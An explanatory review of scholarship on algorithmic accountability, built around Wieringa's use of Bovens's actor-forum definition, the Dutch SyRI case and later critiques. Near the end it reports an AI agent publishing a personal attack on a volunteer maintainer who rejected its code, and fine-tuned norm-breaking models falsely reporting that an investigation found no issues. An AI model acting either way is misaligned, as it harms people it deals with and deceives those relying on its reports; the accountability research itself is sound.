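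Rotterdam's one-cent repayment rule illustrates a different problem, which Kroll and colleagues describe as software locking in one interpretation of a law or policy. Wieringa recommends periodically reviewing whether a system is still needed, whether it works, and whether its original assumptions still hold. The repayment program could easily pass the first two checks, since the city still has debts to collect and the program does what its designers specified. Only the third would prompt a new coalition to ask whether it wants such a strict rule.

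The program that removes personal details from permits has a target of 95 per cent accuracy, which would leave errors in 500 of every 10,000 documents. Wieringa assumes an even split, with personal data still visible in 250 documents and too much removed from the other 250. The target is a problem because it could be met with anywhere from no leaks to 500, depending on how the errors split. The municipality therefore needs to justify a separate limit for each kind of error, because a leak harms the person named in the permit, while an unnecessary deletion only makes the permit less informative.

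### Can a system be an actor?

Wieringa remarks that on Bovens's logic, where accountability follows delegation, it would make sense to start holding the algorithmic system accountable, since officials delegate decisions to software. But the final definition names only human roles as actors. The "e.g." before the list leaves some room for others, as does a remark about the power relation between "actants", Wieringa's term for actors that can be things as well as people.

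The more plausible reading is that the people who commissioned, built and used the system are the actors, and must account for it. A system does not fit the rest of the definition well as an actor. Software can produce an explanation of its output, but people decided to build it, and it is unclear what consequences software could face. Naming the system as the actor would also invite people to blame the computer, which Nissenbaum had identified as a barrier to accountability.

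### Two general findings

The first of Wieringa's two general conclusions from the literature is that writers on algorithms seldom refer to accountability theory. This is plausible, but Wieringa does not count how many of the 61 analysed articles cite Bovens or any other accountability scholar, so readers cannot tell how rare such references were or whether they were becoming more common.

The second is that no single discipline can deal with algorithmic accountability alone. The findings offer more support for this. Danaher and colleagues suggest that technical experts may not know enough about the laws that govern their work, while lawyers and judges may not understand the systems they have to rule on.

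## How later work used, tested and disputed the paper

The clearest evidence of the review's influence comes from two of its critics, Kacianka and Pretschner. In *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), they wrote that Bovens's definition of accountability had recently become popular in computer science because Wieringa used it. They gave no count of papers, but Kacianka knew the field from an earlier survey with colleagues, which found that researchers often built something and called it accountability without basing it on any definition.

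Later authors rely on the review to different degrees. Cooper and colleagues cite it in place of surveying the literature themselves, and as an example of Bovens's influence, but they take their definition of accountability directly from Bovens. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, quote Wieringa's own definition and build on the idea that several actors owe accounts inside and outside an organisation.

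Kacianka and Pretschner also report that, according to the review, algorithmic accountability typically follows Bovens's definition. Wieringa found nearly the opposite, that people writing about algorithms seldom drew on accountability theory at all. Wieringa chose Bovens's definition to organise this literature, and within about two years Kacianka and Pretschner had mistaken that choice for a finding. Their claim became more accurate as more researchers adopted the definition.

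### One definition or many

Kacianka and Pretschner object to treating any single definition of accountability as typical. They think computer scientists should leave the dispute over definitions to the social sciences and learn to build systems that satisfy whichever one somebody chooses. For example, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg gives a "principal", the counterpart of Bovens's forum, the right to punish an agent for failing to explain a decision, and separates this from punishing the agent for the decision itself. Psychologists who study "felt accountability" care whether people expect to be evaluated, even if nobody ever evaluates them. RACI, a management tool that sorts people into responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, allows only one accountable person for each action. That could suit Wieringa's modular accounts, but it rules out two people being jointly accountable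 for one decision.

Kacianka and Pretschner compare these definitions by turning them into structural causal models. Such a model contains variables that it explains and outside variables whose causes it leaves unexplained. Functions give each explained variable its value from the others. In the model's graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Lindberg's definition becomes a chain of arrows from the agent's action to its effect, often through a mediator, such as the power steering that converts a driver's movements into the angle of the wheels. Another arrow runs from the action to the principal. No arrow leaves the principal, because the principal judges from outside the technical system. Engineers can draw a graph of their own system and check whether it contains this pattern. If it doesn't, they can change the design, for instance by adding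 a person who must confirm an order.

Kacianka and Pretschner use the example of the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The police first blamed Herzberg for crossing there, and blame then passed to the distracted safety driver. Volvo, which made the car's chassis, pointed out that Uber had switched off a collision avoidance system that would have prevented the crash. Kacianka and Pretschner compare three ways of dividing control between the driver and the software. In one, the driver cannot influence the car, so their diagram has no arrow from the driver to the collision. On their approach, that driver cannot be accountable for the crash, even if the job title suggests otherwise.

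This helps with the problem of many hands because it can rule people out, but it is less helpful for choosing between definitions. Kacianka and Pretschner argue that disagreements over sanctions have a huge effect on how engineers should design a system, yet they draw the same graph for Lindberg's and Bovens's definitions. The graph shows who could have affected an outcome, but the model doesn't cover what a forum may do about it. Their simpler advice to state which definition one is using is sound. It still applies when there are several forums, as in Wieringa's account, because these add to the people who may ask questions without changing what accountability means.

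### Who deserves an answer

Cooper and colleagues accept the relationship between actor and forum but want to give it a moral basis. They divide it into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. To help answer them, they draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty action. They argue that being to blame is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and that being harmed through someone else's fault is almost always enough for a person to belong to the forum.

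Wieringa's definition allows citizens and interest groups to be forums but doesn't determine which of them are entitled to an account. Machine learning makes it hard to settle who is entitled. A system may make more errors about one group of people while harming only some of its members. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the actor then owes an account to the whole group, which ran the higher risk, or only to the people who were harmed. They leave it to later work to justify particular answers.

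They also show how machine learning has reinforced Nissenbaum's barriers. A small company may adapt a general-purpose model that a large one trained, so a harmful bias could come from the original data, the adaptation, or a use the model's makers never intended. Developers can also pass off errors as the normal behaviour of a statistical system. If a program for detecting tumours achieves its promised accuracy of 94 per cent, its developers may treat the 6 per cent of errors as a fact about the program instead of the result of their own decisions.

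Cooper and colleagues' remedies include audits at each stage of development, which would produce something like Wieringa's modular accounts. They also favour strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. This would move the cost of accidents away from the victims, though Cooper and colleagues do not equate liability with accountability.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, are more worried about the forum. They point out that a regulator depends on developers for information about their systems, and they expect its priorities to drift towards those of the companies it oversees. They therefore add the public as a third party that the forum must answer to, usually through the courts.

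This is difficult in the United States, their main focus, because a court will hear a case only from somebody with "standing". Federal courts require an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. Harms from algorithms are often spread thinly over many people, and the company holds the evidence. When Black video creators sued YouTube for discrimination, they cited an AI researcher's complaints about biased filtering tools at Google, YouTube's sister company. The court replied that it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools.

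Metcalf and colleagues find a better model in environmental law. A developer must document a project's likely effects before a government agency approves it, and opponents can sue the agency for accepting a poor assessment, which is easier than proving that the developer has harmed them directly. Similar assessments for algorithms could give people a right to challenge the assessment even where courts do not recognise the harm. But courts in environmental cases often decide whether the agency followed the proper procedure, and a harmful system might pass that test.

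Wieringa's scheme can accommodate most of this. Citizens and courts are already among the forums, and one organisation can be a forum in one relationship and an actor in another, like the municipality in the welfare-fraud pilot or a regulator that answers to the public. Metcalf and colleagues add a reason to require regulators to answer to the public. Under Wieringa's definition, a regulator questioning a company would still count as accountability even if nobody questioned the regulator.

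### SyRI

Something close to what Metcalf and colleagues wanted had already happened in the Dutch case of SyRI, which Wieringa examined in 2023 to see how well existing forms of accountability work for an algorithmic system. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a government system that linked data about residents, including their work, taxes, debts, benefits and health insurance, to pick out possible welfare fraud for investigation. Municipalities used it between 2015 and 2019, and only in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods", which had high rates of poverty and crime.

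The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both made sound criticisms of the plan before it became law. The authority objected, among other things, that there was no convincing case that SyRI was proportionate or that a less intrusive method would not work. Both houses of parliament still passed the legislation without a debate. Politicians seem to have seen SyRI as just a tool for doing existing work more efficiently.

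Serious scrutiny began only when a coalition of civil society organisations and individuals requested documents under freedom of information law. The government withheld some of the most important documents, including audit reports, and in March 2018 the coalition sued the state. It recruited two well-known writers as plaintiffs, partly so they could discuss the case on television. Newspapers covered the case, members of parliament began to ask questions, and residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested. Rotterdam's mayor cancelled the city's project in July 2019. By then, evaluations had given little reason to keep the system. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI had revealed nothing that officials had not found by other means, and they had followed up none of its leads.

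The court ruled on 5 February 2020, eight days after Wieringa presented the review in Barcelona. It held that the legislation behind SyRI conflicted with the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights and was therefore not binding. The judges accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in using new technology against fraud, but the state had disclosed so little about the risk model that they could not verify how it worked. The government did not appeal.

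Wieringa concludes that political scrutiny before a system comes into use is vital but precarious. Parliament had the power to stop SyRI and did not use it, while the bodies that saw the problems could only advise. The later forums made up for some of this, though on different grounds. The coalition wanted to discuss whether the state should treat its citizens this way at all, whereas the court could only test the legislation against higher law. Wieringa sorts the questions that came up into three kinds: those about the decision to have a system, how it functions, and how people use it in practice. Only parliament and the municipal councils had both the power to act and a remit that covered all three.

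The case supports the idea of a networked account, because the forums achieved together what none had managed alone. It also shows that several forums are not enough if the powerful ones ignore the knowledgeable ones. But this is a single case that became famous because people successfully challenged it, and Wieringa had to reconstruct much of it from documents. A parliamentary debate might have changed nothing. Under Bovens's definition, the Data Protection Authority's early criticism was only advice, and the accountability came later.

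In the SyRI study, Wieringa changed the 2020 list of forums, treating the media as a separate kind of forum and leaving out professional peers. The media category suits this case because newspapers both publicised the lawsuit and judged the system themselves. Because it leaves out peers, the study barely covers whether other data specialists could have challenged the people who built the risk model. Wieringa has since written about municipalities again, in a chapter published in 2025.

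### Inside the organisation

Adensamer and colleagues look at employees who have to work with such systems. A caseworker who once judged each file may now have to check a program's recommendations, with less time for each case and little idea of how the program works. Management chose the program and an outside company built it, but the caseworker often remains responsible for the result. Adensamer and colleagues consider this unfair, because "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making". They also describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which so many people share in a decision that it is unclear who is responsible for it.

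They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to write guidelines for employers and works councils and to build a prototype tool called VERA. The user names everyone involved with a system, then records their tasks, which problems each must deal with, what each has the authority to change, and how they can complain to one another. VERA flags mismatches, such as a department that must deal with problems in how people use the system but has no power to change that use. It also warns if the people who evaluate the system are in charge of its security or its data, since they would be judging their own work.

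VERA is a practical answer to a risk on Wieringa's list, uncertainty about which actor accounts for what. It is also a rare case of the definition informing a tool that an employer could use. But the pandemic prevented Adensamer and colleagues from testing VERA in real organisations, so they relied on discussions with academics and with representatives of employers and labour. The tool also covers actors much better than forums, so an organisation could fill every gap that VERA finds and still have no court, regulator or council examining its system.

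An outside forum will usually want records, and Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues argue in *Accountability Capture* (2025) that keeping them changes the organisation. They use Bovens's model and cite Wieringa among others who have applied it to algorithms. Their main idea comes from the computing scholar Philip Agre, who observed in the 1990s that a computer cannot simply track work as it is already done. Before the organisation can collect and analyse the data, somebody has to break the work into units that the computer can record, make rules for combining them, and get people to work accordingly.

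Their example is an employer that uses an algorithm to check whether staff come to the office as often as required. To defend its decisions to regulators or its own lawyers, the employer must document what counts as attendance, perhaps the number of times somebody taps a card at the door. It may also add monitoring clauses to contracts and ask technical staff to record how the algorithm uses the data. Employees who learn what the algorithm measures may then adapt their behaviour to it. In a survey of 100 practitioners, Chappidi and colleagues found tensions between what organisations and outside bodies wanted from records, and resistance from employees.

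This is somewhat at odds with the 2020 definition, in which an account explains a system that already exists. If the duty to give an account alters the system, the forum is partly examining the effects of its own demands. Records are still necessary, since the SyRI judges could not do their job properly without them, but a forum should ask what an organisation changed in order to produce them. European law also requires many such records, but this isn't evidence of the review's influence, because the General Data Protection Regulation dates from 2016.

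### When the system acts for itself

Wieringa's examples were programs that flagged, sorted or calculated. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They paraphrase Wieringa's definition and then ask what happens when no suitable actor is available. Cooper and colleagues had treated the obstacles to accountability as barriers that people could weaken, but Nguyen and colleagues think that some arrangements of people, technology and institutions make accountability impossible.

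Nguyen and colleagues drew up 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and detected 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One OpenClaw agent had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

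The case illustrates well how a forum can have nobody to question, but it is weaker evidence that accountability was impossible. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that the agent's operator could have prevented its behaviour, and a rule requiring operators to identify themselves would have given the forum its actor. They allow for this by claiming only that accountability is out of reach while an arrangement stays as it is, so what they describe differs less from a barrier than it first appears. The score of 17 is also hard to interpret without scores for other systems. A greater difficulty for Wieringa's definition is that agents can start other agents, so the list of people and programs involved may grow faster than anybody can trace it.

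Nguyen tried a different approach with other co-authors in *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026). They cite Wieringa for the view that several people answer for a system, but treat the system itself as a "proxy actor" and its stated reasons as its account. They stress that this is an auditing device and does not make the system a moral or legal person.

They trained two versions of each of three small open models, one on social norms collected from online communities and the other on reversed, norm-breaking versions of those norms. They gave the models dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. In one, a model had to report on an investigation in which executives had interfered unfairly. The original Llama model disclosed the interference, while its norm-breaking version reported that the investigation had found no issues and explained that this would protect the company's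 reputation. Under neutral instructions, such self-interested reasons made up about 85 per cent of the norm-breaking Llama model's explanations and about 65 per cent of those from another model, Pixtral. The third, Qwen, still gave mostly moral reasons. Instructions from whoever set up the model could bring out or suppress the self-interested reasoning.

A model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its answer. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a forum always judges the explanation it receives, since it cannot see into an official's mind either. But a forum can check an official's explanation against documents and other witnesses, and punish the official for lying. The results fit Wieringa's original definition rather well, because they trace the model's conduct to people who chose the training data, adapted the model and wrote its instructions. Each of them could give a modular account.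 The forum could then use the model's explanation as evidence when questioning them.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, go further and ask how software agents could give accounts and demand them from one another. In their imagined earthquake rescue, a robot delivers supplies late, and its human operator asks why. The robot explains that it made way for a rescue and then met an obstacle missing from its map, and that its rules did not allow it to request a new survey. The operator changes the rule and orders more frequent mapping, which postpones drone maintenance. When several drones fail a few days later, a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician. The robot's explanation is useful because it leads to a better rule, but only the operator has to justify a decision.
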